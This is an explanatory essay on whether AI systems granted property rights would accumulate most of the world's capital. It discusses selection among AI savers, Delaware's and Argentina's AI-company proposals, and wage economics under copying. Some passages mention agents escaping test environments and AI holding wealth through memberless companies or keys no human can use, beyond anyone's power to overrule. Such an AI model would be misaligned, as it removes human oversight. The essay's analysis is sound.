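# Whether AI Systems Allowed to Own Assets Would Come to Hold Most Capital

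## The argument in outline

AI-owned capital consists of assets whose returns belong, legally or in practice, to an AI system, with no human entitled to them. The law does not ordinarily provide for this today. In the podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib said that by default AI systems are the property of the companies that make them or the people who own them. Several writers have asked who would hold the world's wealth if AI systems could own assets, keep what they earned and invest it. One answer is that the AI systems that save and grow fastest would come to hold most capital. On this view, the shift could happen peacefully, even if only a few AI systems wanted wealth at the start.

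The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put this case to the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell in June 2026. Imas directs work on the economics of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, and Trammell heads economics at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They had been discussing what would stay scarce once machines could do nearly all work. Imas had proposed services where the buyer values a human's presence, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis in person.

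Patel said that evolution selected humans with particular drives, which now determine what the hundred-trillion-dollar world economy produces. Selection would act on AI systems too, because things that grow become more common. An AI system that likes paying for human company will probably accumulate less wealth than one that saves more and always wants more of some resource, most obviously computing power. As the savers' share of the economy grows, more of what everyone produces goes to fill their orders, until their preferences determine the direction of the whole economy.

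Patel's claim covered individual AI systems and firms that contain them, and it assumed a world in which AI systems do not kill or overthrow anyone. It did not depend on what most AI systems want. "You just need a couple of agents that think this way," Patel said. Imas doubted that many owners would want wealth without limit, but he said he had nothing to offer on the possibility that a few exceptions might be enough. Trammell thought such exceptions already exist among rich humans, whose heirs and foundations have so far spent the money.

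*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) made a version of the argument two years earlier, without any selection among AI systems. It supposes that humans begin with all the capital and that the economy grows fast in sectors they understand poorly. Because they cannot charge AI agents the full value of every deal, the agents keep some of the gain and reinvest it. Each round of growth leaves the original owners with a smaller fraction of the total. The pace depends heavily on how much the agents take. If they take 1 per cent in each round, the original owners still hold half after 69 rounds; if they take 50 per cent, the original owners hold about 3 per cent after five. Beren expects dilution within a few generations, which fits the 50 per cent case much better than the 1 per cent case.

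### Capital, return, saving and wealth share

Suppose a teachers' pension fund owns all of a $100 million company that runs refrigerated warehouses. The company's capital is its buildings, chillers and forklifts. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) use "capital" to mean everything productive besides labour, even a barber's chair and scissors.

The return is what the capital earns in a year, after costs, as a fraction of its value. If the warehouses clear $8 million, the return is 8 per cent. Saving is the part of that income the owner does not spend. If the fund pays $6 million to retired teachers and puts $2 million into new warehouses, it saves a quarter of its income, and its wealth grows by a quarter of 8 per cent, or 2 per cent. For an owner who lives off capital alone, wealth grows at a rate equal to the return multiplied by the saving rate.

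If a second owner has an identical company but reinvests everything, that owner's wealth grows at 8 per cent a year, and the growth gap between the two is six percentage points. After a year the fund has $102 million and the other owner has $108 million. The fund is richer, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 per cent to 48.6 per cent. A group's wealth share is its fraction of all privately held wealth, and it can fall for decades while the group gets steadily richer. Beren expects something like this to happen to humans.

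At present, accumulating capital lowers the return on it and raises wages, which partly limits how far heavy savers can pull ahead. A worker with two hands, for example, gets little from a third hammer. Trammell and Patel think this effect has kept capital accumulation from widening inequality indefinitely. Workers still receive roughly 60 per cent of income as wages, and owners of capital receive most of the rest.

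Full automation, in which machines can do all productive work, would remove the correction. People might still work, but nobody would need to hire them. New machines would stay useful as they multiplied because other machines could operate them. Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to owners of capital to approach 100%, although Trammell said in the interview that it might not if people quickly had as many machine-made goods as they wanted.

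Their essay also gives the conditions under which inequality would stabilise after full automation: everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no sudden losses, saves the same fraction and earns the same return. If one group saves a larger fraction or earns a higher return, it grows increasingly richer than the rest. The essay expects that group to be the richest and most patient humans, or their heirs. A reader commenting on the essay objected that the owners would more likely be AI systems, and cited Beren. Both forecasts rely on the same mechanism but differ over who can own assets.

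### Three claims about AI and capital

Writers on this subject often confuse the claims that AI is capital, that it controls capital and that it owns capital. The warehouse company can pass through all three situations.

Suppose first that a company owned by a pension fund buys software to plan deliveries and set its chillers. The software is capital in the same sense as the chillers, and any profit it adds goes to the fund. *AI and the Economy* (2026) likewise treats AI as a factor of production that people create through investment, though an unusual one, since it costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy. Trammell and Patel mostly reason in these terms too, and describe future entrepreneurs as "pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

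Next the fund dismisses the managers and lets an AI system run the company. Legally this is a modest step from existing practice, because owners already delegate business decisions to managers, as *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) explains. There is now $100 million of AI-controlled capital, meaning assets that an AI system manages, whoever is entitled to the returns. AI-owned capital is still zero, because the fund remains the residual claimant, entitled to whatever is left after the business has paid its costs.

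That entitlement can weaken. Beren points out that investors have little control over the managers of firms they nominally own, and expects them to have even less where the managers are faster and better informed than any human overseer. A practical test is whether the fund can draw a dividend, sell its shares or replace the AI system. If it has permanently lost all of these powers, the returns belong in practice to the AI system, even if the share register names the fund as owner.

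Last, the AI system becomes the legal owner. Suppose a statute grants it legal personhood, the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. It then buys the company from the fund at a fair price of $100 million. The sale itself doesn't change either one's share of wealth, because they exchange a company for cash of equal value. Those shares change in the years before and after the sale, when the AI system keeps more of its income than the fund does.

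This makes Patel's argument about firms weaker than his argument about individual AI systems, at least as a forecast of ownership. An AI-run firm that reinvests all its profit may well outgrow one that pays dividends, but the growth belongs to its shareholders. In Patel's own example, Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his portion, but he prefers to let the company build more data centres. The economy shifts toward data centres, but a human still owns the shares. Selection among AI-run firms could therefore change the economy's preferences as Patel describes while AI systems still owned no capital.

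The statistics also depend on the category. Patel asked how a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself in each star system it reaches, would appear in gross domestic product. Trammell said that depended on whether people "recognize it as a person that owns itself". If they do, the probe is a buyer choosing between another probe and a ballet ticket, but otherwise economists might not count its activity as part of the economy.

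### The chain of conditions

In *Dos Capital*, a commentary on Trammell and Patel's essay, Zvi complains that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. Six things have to be true for AI systems to end up with most capital by the route Patel describes.

1. **AI systems can own assets.** If they cannot, their earnings go to somebody else, and selection works on human owners, firms and foundations, much as Trammell and Patel describe. Personhood may not be the only way in. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that gathers its articles, mails them and collects subscriptions; if every record of its owner vanished, it would carry on. He would have property law hand such a business to whoever takes custody of it, which would return the income to a human or a company.

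2. **They earn more than they cost.** Fagan takes from the economist Tyler Cowen the case of a bot that receives payments, pays its server and software fees and invests in new capabilities. There has to be something left to invest. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds a further charge, since developers would want AI systems to hand over part of their wages to cover training as well as running costs. An AI system that clears nothing after all this can own property in law and never have any, unless someone gives it some.

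3. **They reinvest more than humans do, or earn higher returns.** Without a growth gap, the AI wealth share stays wherever it began, which is close to zero. One reason to doubt an advantage in returns appears in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, which relays the argument that everyone will have access to about equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same rate. Saving would then have to do all the work. It might: the pension fund has teachers to pay, and an AI system has only its own upkeep.

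4. **The habit persists in their successors.** Developers retrain and replace AI systems, and a later version might spend what an earlier one saved. AI fortunes would then build up and scatter. Trammell and Patel observe that it may be much easier to commit an AI agent to a policy than a human, which would help the habit last. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, give a reason for thinking it could also spread, because AI systems whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common without intending to reproduce. But the trait that spreads in their model need not be thrift. Where AI systems depend on humans to restore them after a shared failure, and humans mostly restore the ones that have helped them, selection can favour spending resources on human welfare. That result weakens as AI systems learn to restore themselves.

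5. **Human owners cannot match them.** Humans begin with nearly everything, so a few determined human savers are enough to break this condition. If a family trust reinvests all its income at the same return as the AI systems, they never gain on it. Capital would still concentrate, in the hands of AI systems and such trusts together, and the ratio between the two would stay where it started. The owners whom Trammell and Patel expect to win start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can bind themselves to go on doing so. AI systems might have every one of these advantages except the first.

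6. **Law and politics let it continue.** An annual tax on AI-owned wealth that takes as much as the growth gap adds would halt the shift, and confiscation would reverse it. The permission has to last as long as the compounding does. On the other hand it need not be universal, since owners can move new investment to a country with lower taxes. Guive thinks owners would resist confiscation even of AI property, for fear of becoming the next target. There is a rough parallel, with a foreign owner in place of an AI system, in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). In that simulation a foreign owner draws a rent from an automated economy (income above what is needed to keep a resource in use), pays no tax on it and reinvests it, and climbs toward 70 per cent of the country's capital stock. Taxes on the rent also slow the climb. In the most extreme case, with the rent near half of all output,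 the full set of measures keeps foreign ownership below 60 per cent.

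## How an AI system could come to own assets

In law, only a person can own property, either a natural person or a juristic person. Natural persons are human beings, and juristic persons are bodies, such as companies, that have some of the same legal powers. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces the idea of a juristic person to 1250, when Pope Innocent IV explained in a commentary on church law how a monastery could hold rights without having a soul.

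Only humans and legal entities such as companies can own assets, and AI systems are currently neither. An AI system could still come to hold wealth by acting through a company or a trust, by keeping digital money that nobody else can move, or by becoming a legal person under a new statute. These routes differ in who is entitled to the profits left after all other claims are paid, and that party gets richer as the profits compound.

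### Companies that an AI system runs

The pension fund's warehouse company could probably put an AI system in charge today. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), a 2023 paper in *Science* argued that nothing in the law of several American states clearly prevents this. The fund would still be entitled to whatever remained after the company paid everyone else with a claim on it.

Delaware, where most American companies incorporate, may create a legal form for AI-run companies. In July 2026 the state's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, in a *Fortune* article co-written with John Nay. Nay also co-wrote the *Science* paper and runs Norm AI, a firm that encodes laws and regulations into AI systems. An AI agent would run the AIC's daily business. At the agent's direction, the AIC could hold and sell property, take on obligations,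 and sue or be sued in its own name.

Each AIC would have a single member, either a human or an entity such as a corporation. According to *‘Not putting brakes on’*, a report from the Philadelphia public radio station WHYY, the main duties would be for the member to keep the AIC adequately capitalised and for the agent to log its activities. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only if the member had left the AIC short of capital or used it for fraud or other lawbreaking.

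WHYY describes the agent as able to own assets, but by Stan's account the AIC would be the owner and the agent would only direct it. The difference determines who gets the profit. In a company with one member, that member is ordinarily entitled to whatever the company pays out and anything left when it closes. The agent runs the business but has no such entitlement. If the pension fund put its warehouses into an AIC and the agent doubled their yearly profit of $8 million, the extra $8 million a year would belong to the fund.

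Having one AIC own another would not change this. Every AIC has a member, so the chain of ownership eventually leads to a human or an ordinary corporation, unless the companies own one another in a ring, which a legislature could forbid. The draft does not require an AIC to seek a profit. One that existed to run a charity's servers might never pay anything out, and the agent could keep expanding it as long as the member left the money in the company.

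No AIC exists yet. Delaware's lawmakers are likely to consider the draft when they return in January 2027. If they pass it, organisations would have 30 months to apply to join a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with its own committee and administrator. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, so it could not use other people's deposits to grow, though it might still buy shares or land.

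The criticism so far mostly concerns harm to outsiders. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware had no overall plan for dealing with the consequences of AI-governed companies. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania worried about "outsourcing liability". State senator Stephanie Hansen was uneasy about recent cases in which AI agents escaped from test environments. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's sandbox subcommittee, answered that those agents had escaped from technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware proposes a legal sandbox with rules and a time limit. Norm AI's executives concede in background material that the behaviour of AI agents "may not be fully predictable".

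These objections do not change who owns the assets. An unpredictable agent could lose the member's capital or injure a stranger, but it could not lawfully keep the profit.

### Companies with no human members

An AI system could in principle control a company that has no human members. A founder could form a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the AI system's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Nobody would be entitled to the profit, and the AI system would decide what to do with it. The company would legally own its assets, but in practice they would be AI-owned capital. The main obstacle is that many company statutes dissolve a company with no members unless somebody joins within a set time.

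On 3 June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, appeared to offer a way past that obstacle when they announced a "non-human corporation" in the *Financial Times* (Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, 2026). AI agents or robots would own and operate it, and human shareholders would be optional. The government had sent a companies bill to Congress a few days earlier, but press accounts differ on whether the bill provides for such a corporation. Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, for instance, describes businesses that AI agents would operate but does not mention AI owners.

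The legal text is narrower than the announcement. Article 14 of the executive's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines an "Automated Company" as a company of any ordinary type that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Such a company must include "Automatizada" in its name and is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the same definition from the bill that reached the Senate.

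Article 14 deals with who does the work, and Articles 1 and 10 with who can own the company. Article 1 requires a company to have one or more persons as partners, and Article 10 requires the bylaws to identify each partner as a human or a legal person. An AI system is neither, so it can't become a shareholder in an Automated Company. A company may have no human among its direct partners, because another company can be the partner, but that is true of any subsidiary. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* interprets the bill the same way: the company would own the rights and assets, and a program such as ChatGPT would not acquire legal personality.

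Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that, under the original bill, AI agents could fill the board of directors in place of humans.

It also leaves some room for AI ownership in practice. Under Article 1 the bylaws may direct the profits anywhere, and under Article 24 an association can be a partner. An association whose own members cannot draw profits could therefore set up an Automated Company whose bylaws commit all the profit to computing power for the AI system that runs it. No human would be entitled to the money, though humans would still govern the association and could rewrite the bylaws. It would be simpler for a human to hold the shares on the AI system's behalf, but Articles 20 and 21 prohibit front men and make them personally liable without limit.

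Opposition to the bill grew over the winter hearings. Sturzenegger defended automated companies in the Senate on 24 June, saying there was no reason to think they would be less safe, according to Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). A judge and a prosecutor told senators that without an identifiable human there is nobody to hold liable. The country's main industrial association asked senators to drop the idea, as Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas* reports. More than thirty civil society groups also wanted Article 14 deleted, arguing that the only human left would be a figurehead legal representative, according to Minuto Uno's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs en la mira*.

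Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the government's allies revived the stalled committee debate on 11 August. That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced amendments that would require responsible humans. The bill was still in the Senate in late September, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). Meanwhile, the companies registry had brought in other parts of the reform by resolution, including permission to use crypto-assets to pay in a company's capital. At the start of October the bill was not in force and its wording could still change.

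Bullrich's amendment would give injured parties someone to pursue, but it would not settle who gets the profit, since a salaried compliance officer can be responsible for a company without a claim on its income. A rival bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would go further by requiring every automated company to have a responsible human who lives in Argentina. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, managers and partners who had tolerated the vacancy would be personally liable for obligations that arose during it.

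The rival bill would also require companies to name their beneficial owners, meaning any human who holds more than 10 per cent of the capital or votes or who controls the company by other means. Ownership would be traced through trusts and layers of companies to the human who ultimately controls or benefits. If the founders set up a company so that no human ultimately controlled it or benefited from it, they would have nobody to name, and the registry could not treat their fast-track application as complete.

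### Trusts and crypto wallets

In a trust, a trustee holds title to assets and must use them for somebody else or for a stated purpose. An AI system cannot be an ordinary beneficiary, because a beneficiary is a person who can go to court if the trustee misbehaves. But a trust's purpose could be to keep an AI system running. Many American states allow a trust for the care of a pet, which cannot own property either. Any money left when the pet dies usually goes to the person who set up the trust or that person's heirs, and in many states a court can remove money the pet doesn't need.

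A trust for an AI system might work similarly, but pay for electricity and chips instead of food. The AI system would get its upkeep, and a human would have a claim to whatever remained. Such a trust would be a poor way to accumulate capital unless the law let it last indefinitely and hold much more than the upkeep costs.

An AI system can control a crypto wallet without a legal person. A cryptocurrency network moves coins when it receives an instruction signed with the right private key, a long secret number, without checking who signed it. If an AI system generates a key that no human sees, no human can spend the coins. A court might rule that they belong to the developer or to whoever operated the system. Under Fagan's proposal, an ownerless business would go to whoever took custody of it. But none of these people could collect the coins without the key, so the AI system would be the residual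 claimant in practice.

An AI system that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet could still lose control of the coins, because whoever owns the computers it runs on can usually search their memory for the key or switch them off. The coins also have limited uses. A seller may accept them for a warehouse, but the land registry will require a person's name on the title. An AI system with only a wallet would mostly be able to hold digital assets and buy services, such as rented computing power.

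Companies whose shares exist as crypto tokens could widen that range. Argentina's bill has a chapter on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which operate wholly or partly by the rules in a software protocol. MDZ reports that the protocol can also set how a DAO distributes its profits, and that tokens can represent its members' shares. If a DAO owned the warehouses and an AI system had the only key to the DAO's tokens, the AI system could receive the profits even though it could not legally own anything. A court might not recognise the AI system as a member, however.

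The Cámara de Diputados bill would make this risky for any humans involved. A DAO that failed to identify its beneficial owners would lose limited liability. If it operated anonymously, the people who actually governed its protocol or benefited from it would be personally liable for its debts.

### Making the AI system a person

A legislature could instead make the AI system itself a legal person, and so the residual claimant in law. The statute need not give it every right that humans have. Hoel and Aguirre divide rights into powers, such as voting and holding property, and protections, such as protection from torture. A legislature could let an AI system own property without letting it vote. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued for letting AI systems hold property and make contracts.

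The statute would have to define the owner, which is hard because an operator can run thousands of copies of one model at once, delete some and retrain the rest. A bank account might belong to the model, to one copy or to all the copies jointly. Hoel and Aguirre regard the swarm-like nature of current systems as a growing problem for the idea that they could have the kind of personhood humans have. The Buenos Aires researchers whom iProfesional cites say that copying makes it harder to apply controls designed for people. A company avoids the difficulty of defining the owner, because its entry in the register stays the same whatever software runs it. A company therefore looks like the more practical owner for a fortune that has to survive many model upgrades.

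Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit legal personhood for AI. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah are among them, and their statutes also exclude animals and inanimate objects. These bans may not affect Delaware's plan, because the AIC would be the legal person and the agent would only run it. Hoel and Aguirre think, however, that this would give the agent a corporation's rights in practice. States also ordinarily recognise companies from other states, so Idaho's ban might not stop an AIC from buying land there.

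### The dispute over personhood

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the *Financial Times*. In Daily Maverick's summary, he argued that personhood would give an AI system access to the financial, economic and political systems, with no human left to hold accountable. An AI system does not fear prison as executives do, so it might take risks or exploit loopholes that would deter a human. He warned that a country that went ahead could become an "AI-state", where non-human corporations govern the inhabitants. Milei had presented his proposal as the successor to the limited liability company, which he credited to the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Harari replied that the same company had governed people in Batavia, now Jakarta, for its own enrichment.

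In his 18 June response, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026), Milei argued that legal personhood gives an organisation a net worth that victims can claim against, so the case for it is stronger if AI-run firms are riskier than others. He said these firms would face the same penalties as firms with human managers, and that the legal system could dissolve them or attach their assets. On Batavia, he replied that the Dutch East India Company had an army and the right to make treaties because a state had delegated those powers to it.

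Milei also found a tension in Harari's argument. Harari argued that AI systems would be reckless because they cannot go to prison, but also that they would see bankruptcy as death and do everything to avoid it. Milei concluded that they would probably be more cautious than humans and obey the law. That doesn't quite follow, since an AI system willing to do anything to avoid bankruptcy might break the law.

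Milei has a fair point about liability, because a registered company with assets is much easier to sue than an anonymous wallet. But his remedies, fines and dissolution, do little about gradual accumulation. They punish wrongdoing, so a court would have no reason to use them against an AI system that saves its lawful earnings for fifty years.

Milei did consider concentration. He expects AI to make it easier to enter many lines of business, which should produce many small firms instead of a few dominant ones. But the size of firms is a poor guide to who owns them, and AI systems that owned ten thousand small companies would hold as much capital as if they owned one large company of the same total value. Milei also argued that a world of haves and have-nots would "simply grind to a halt" because demand could not keep pace with supply. In Patel's scenario, however, the AI systems provide that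 demand themselves by ordering more computing power.

Some critics think the gains from AI personhood would go to humans. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Pasquale (2024) compares robot rights to corporate rights. He argues that the most important effect of corporate rights has been to strengthen capital's influence over politics and law at the expense of workers, consumers and voters, and that rights for machines would threaten to put the present AI industry beyond legal accountability. If these critics are right, many AI "owners" would be fronts, and the person or company behind them would be the residual claimant.

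Hoel and Aguirre are more worried about the AI systems themselves. They argue that granting AI almost any right, including the creation of machine-only corporations, starts a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. How likely that slide is depends partly on whether lawmakers can grant control and nothing more, as Delaware's draft tries to do. Hoel and Aguirre would require a natural person to control every AI system. They would also require AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be readable in court, so that nobody could use the systems to avoid liability.

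Requiring human control would rule out the company without members and the secret wallet, because both work only if nobody can overrule the AI system. It would not by itself prevent an AI system from being entitled to the profits of a business that a human directs, just as a child can own a company that a guardian runs.

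## Whether AI systems would earn more than they cost to run

An AI system with the legal right to own property could save only if it earned more than it paid for chips, electricity and any debt to its developer. Economists who have considered workers that anyone can copy mostly expect competition to push earnings down to the level of these costs, although their reasoning allows several exceptions.

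### Wages when workers can be copied

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out the argument for a different kind of machine mind. He supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as software before anyone can write a human-level program from scratch. He calls the result an upload, and in later work an em, short for emulation. An upload behaves like the person it came from, but it is a file, so running another copy takes only another computer.

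Hanson's example is an upload who practises contract law and doesn't care whether there are more people like herself. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have no possessions and would live on its earnings. She agrees if the copy's expected wage, plus interest on any money it starts with, covers the least she would consider worth living on. When wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning justifies more copies, but each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their pay. She stops when the wage falls to her minimum.

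Most uploads might refuse to do this, but a few willing ones would be enough. Hanson expects the wage to fall close to the lowest that any one capable upload will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of that upload. His argument requires only that there be too many willing uploads for them to collude to keep wages up. Patel's argument also depends on only a few unusual agents, but in Hanson's, those few would eliminate the earnings that Patel's savers would have to live on.

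An AI system might accept even lower pay than an upload, since it has no human habits to support. Its minimum could be the cost of its hardware and power. Suppose checking insurance claims pays $10 an hour because human checkers charge that much. A copy of an AI system costs $1 an hour to run: 60 cents for chips, 30 cents for electricity and 10 cents for the building and its land. The first copy clears $9 an hour. A rival can charge $8 and still clear $7, and someone else can undercut the rival. The table assumes that a copy works 24 hours a day.

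| Pay per hour | Left after running costs | One copy's surplus in a year | Customer's saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $9 | $78,840 | $0 |
| $5 | $4 | $35,040 | $5 |
| $2 | $1 | $8,760 | $8 |
| $1 | $0 | $0 | $9 |

If a copy of an AI system costs $1 to run, starting another is profitable while each copy earns $2, but not once each earns only $1. At that point, even a thousand copies would make no profit in total.

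Hanson later gave Gizmodo a fuller formula, in which the wage for a job falls to the sum of three things: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training for that job divided by the number of trained copies, and the extra payoff needed to get a second productive competitor to enter. If training a claims checker costs $20 million and there are 1,000 copies, the training cost is $20,000 per copy, or about $1.14 an hour over two years of continuous work. With 100,000 copies, it is about a cent an hour. The training portion of the wage repays whoever financed the training, so only the extra payoff is a true surplus.

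Wages can stay low while an economy grows very fast. In Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson explains that the population of brain emulations, or ems, could grow as fast as factories make computer hardware, so extra capital would always have workers to use it. His baseline economy at least doubles every month, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book on the subject. Most ems in that economy would still earn just enough to pay for energy and rent their hardware.

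Free copying pushes down the pay for work, but capital still earns a return. An AI system that owned its chips would collect the 60 cents an hour that others pay in rent, and it could reinvest that money as a human owner could. However, a system that starts with no capital and earns only its upkeep would have nothing left over to buy its first chip.

### Who collects the gain

If factories can build chips as fast as operators want them, customers get the $9. Insurers pay less for each claim and, if they compete, pass the saving on to policyholders.

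When chips are scarce, their owners collect the surplus instead. If there were enough chips for only a million hours of claims checking, but insurers wanted five million hours at $1 an hour, the price might rise to $6. Operators would then bid up the chip rental from 60 cents an hour to $5.60, so the AI system would still have nothing left after costs.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion about the whole economy. He assumes that enough computing power can do any valuable work, and that computing power keeps growing. Once machines do all the work on which growth depends, output in the simplest case becomes a sum:

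output = A × (Q + H)

A person whose job would take five units of computing power earns five times the output that one more unit produces. That wage stays positive but does not rise as the economy's stock of computing power grows. If Q is that stock and H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, labour's share of income is at most H / (Q + H). Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, so labour's share approaches zero as Q grows.

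In this economy, most income goes to the owners of computing power. An AI system earns no wage separate from the price of the computing power it uses, which goes to whoever owns the machines. Restrepo discloses that he sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, is less sure that anyone with chips will do well. Song's model contains a cheap automated good, something in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. It yields an accounting identity:

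rent on the scarce asset = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

M is the economy's stock of ordinary resources, and qX is the part of M used to make X units of the automated good at a price of q each. β/γ measures how much people like to spend on land compared with everything else. Suppose β/γ is 1, M is $100 and automated goods use $40, so land earns $60. Automation then cuts the price of those goods by 90 per cent. If people buy five times as many, they spend $20 on them and land earns $80. If they buy twenty times as many, they spend $80 and land earns $20. Cheaper AI work therefore enriches landowners only if total spending on it falls.

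Song applies the same reasoning to computing power. If chips are one ingredient among several and demand for the product is fixed, better software lets the existing chips do more work and their rent falls almost to zero, from 64 to a few millionths in Song's simulation. If chips instead strictly limit output and demand keeps reaching that limit, the rent rises from 446 to 607. Restrepo's economy is closer to the second case because it always has a use for another unit of computing power. Song reports using AI tools extensively for the derivations and drafting, but the identity is easy to check by hand. All the numbers are synthetic, so the simulated rents are not forecasts.

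Which input to production is scarcest could also change over time. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* suggests that in the short term AI workers may be easier to multiply than buildings and machines, which would make physical capital scarce. In the long run, it predicts that land and energy will be the main constraints, because investment cannot produce more of them. To benefit, an AI system would have to own whichever asset was scarce at the time, and most of these assets already have human, corporate or state owners.

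In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018), an economist at the University of Virginia, describes both people and machines as entities that absorb resources to maintain or multiply themselves and supply work to the economy. The machines he has in mind are computer systems that act autonomously, sense and affect their surroundings, and pursue goals (Darden School of Business, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*). In his account, output depends on human work, machine work and a factor in fixed supply, such as land or energy. As machines multiply, they compete with people for that factor. Korinek calls this a Malthusian race, after the theory that population grows until it presses against its means of subsistence. He thinks it could leave many humans without enough to live on.

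But absorbing resources is different from owning them. If a billion copies each earn $1 an hour and spend it all on chips and power, they absorb a billion dollars an hour and own nothing. Machines could therefore account for most of the world's spending in Korinek's sense while AI systems owned no capital. He lists three ways for machines to gain command over resources within a market economy, which are an initial endowment, superior productivity and greater patience. But if rivals can copy a productive machine, its productivity raises its income only until they do, and patience doesn't help a machine that has no income to save.

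According to the Darden School of Business, Korinek also calls Google and Facebook the clearest current examples of such agents, since they accumulate wealth and spend it on more servers. But those companies' profits belong to their shareholders.

Hanson's forecast, in which uploads are copied freely, is fairly good for humans who already own capital. If uploads compete hard for loans, a large part of their wages would go to repaying the investors who financed their computers. A person with shares in those lenders could stop working and still get richer. Hanson warns that people would have to diversify before their wages fell, and that many might not. Bryan Caplan, another economist, summed up a later conversation with Hanson for Econlib: machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only their subsistence, while humans kept consuming well above that level.

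### What could leave a surplus

Free copying is an extreme assumption. It means that anyone can get an equally good worker, customers don't care which one they use, and nobody restricts the number of copies.

Hanson thinks some families of copies would want to decide centrally how many copies to make, much as a software firm recovers its investment by charging more than the cost of one more copy. If one family had the only capable claims checker and kept it scarce enough to hold the price at $4, each copy would clear $3 before training costs. AI companies can do something like this by keeping secret a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, but then the company receives the $3. The AI system would have to control its own copying to keep the money, and a rival might still train something just as good.

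Reputation is harder to copy than skill. Insurers might pay $1.50 an hour for a checker with ten years of honest work when an unknown one charged $1. Hanson expects large families of standardised workers to have an advantage in building a reputation, presumably because a client who has dealt with one copy knows roughly what to expect from the next. But he also suggests that lenders could refuse to lend to any member of a family if one copy had purposely defaulted.

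Experience on the job may also let AI systems earn more than they cost to run, for similar reasons. Hanson points out that workers in most jobs learn mainly by watching and working with colleagues. An AI system that has handled one insurer's claims for five years may know things a new copy from the developer wouldn't, such as which garages inflate their bills. If the system controls that private data, it can charge the insurer nearly as much as teaching a replacement would cost. Insurers would presumably foresee this and write contracts that let them keep the records.

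Land, power rights and other scarce assets would bring in money whatever happened to wages. To buy them, an AI system would need either a gift or a period of high earnings. Hanson gives some reason to expect such a period, since labour markets take time to absorb new workers and each job is somewhat different. In the insurance example, one copy working for six months at the original $10 would clear about $39,000. It could buy land with that money and collect rent long after its wage had fallen to $1.

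How much AI systems could save therefore depends heavily on when they gain legal rights. While they cannot own anything, the profits from this early period go to developers and the businesses that use the systems. AI systems that gained a right to wages in the first profitable months could start with real savings, but if a legislature waited until AI labour was cheap, those wages would leave little to save after running costs.

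### Paying back the developer

Guive Assadi thinks property rights would give AI systems a reason not to rebel, and he expects developers to build systems that want to repay the cost of their training. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the interviewer Daniel Filan asked why humans would build AI systems if those systems had property rights. Assadi recalled that Filan had once asked Peter Salib whether a similar proposal was secretly a pause on AI development, since nobody would want to build an expensive system that could demand wages. Assadi answered that a developer would still build the system if it was confident that the system would voluntarily hand over much or all of its pay. He thought Anthropic could fairly easily train a Claude model to do so. He accepted that the right to wages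 would discourage developers who could not count on this, and he regarded that as an advantage.

Assadi also suggested a compromise in which the law gives the developer part of the AI system's wages, or a stake of less than 100 per cent in the system. He considered treating the training cost as a signing bonus for a new employee, but doubted that this would work. By his understanding, training a model costs about as much as running it over its whole life, and employers don't pay signing bonuses of half an employee's total compensation.

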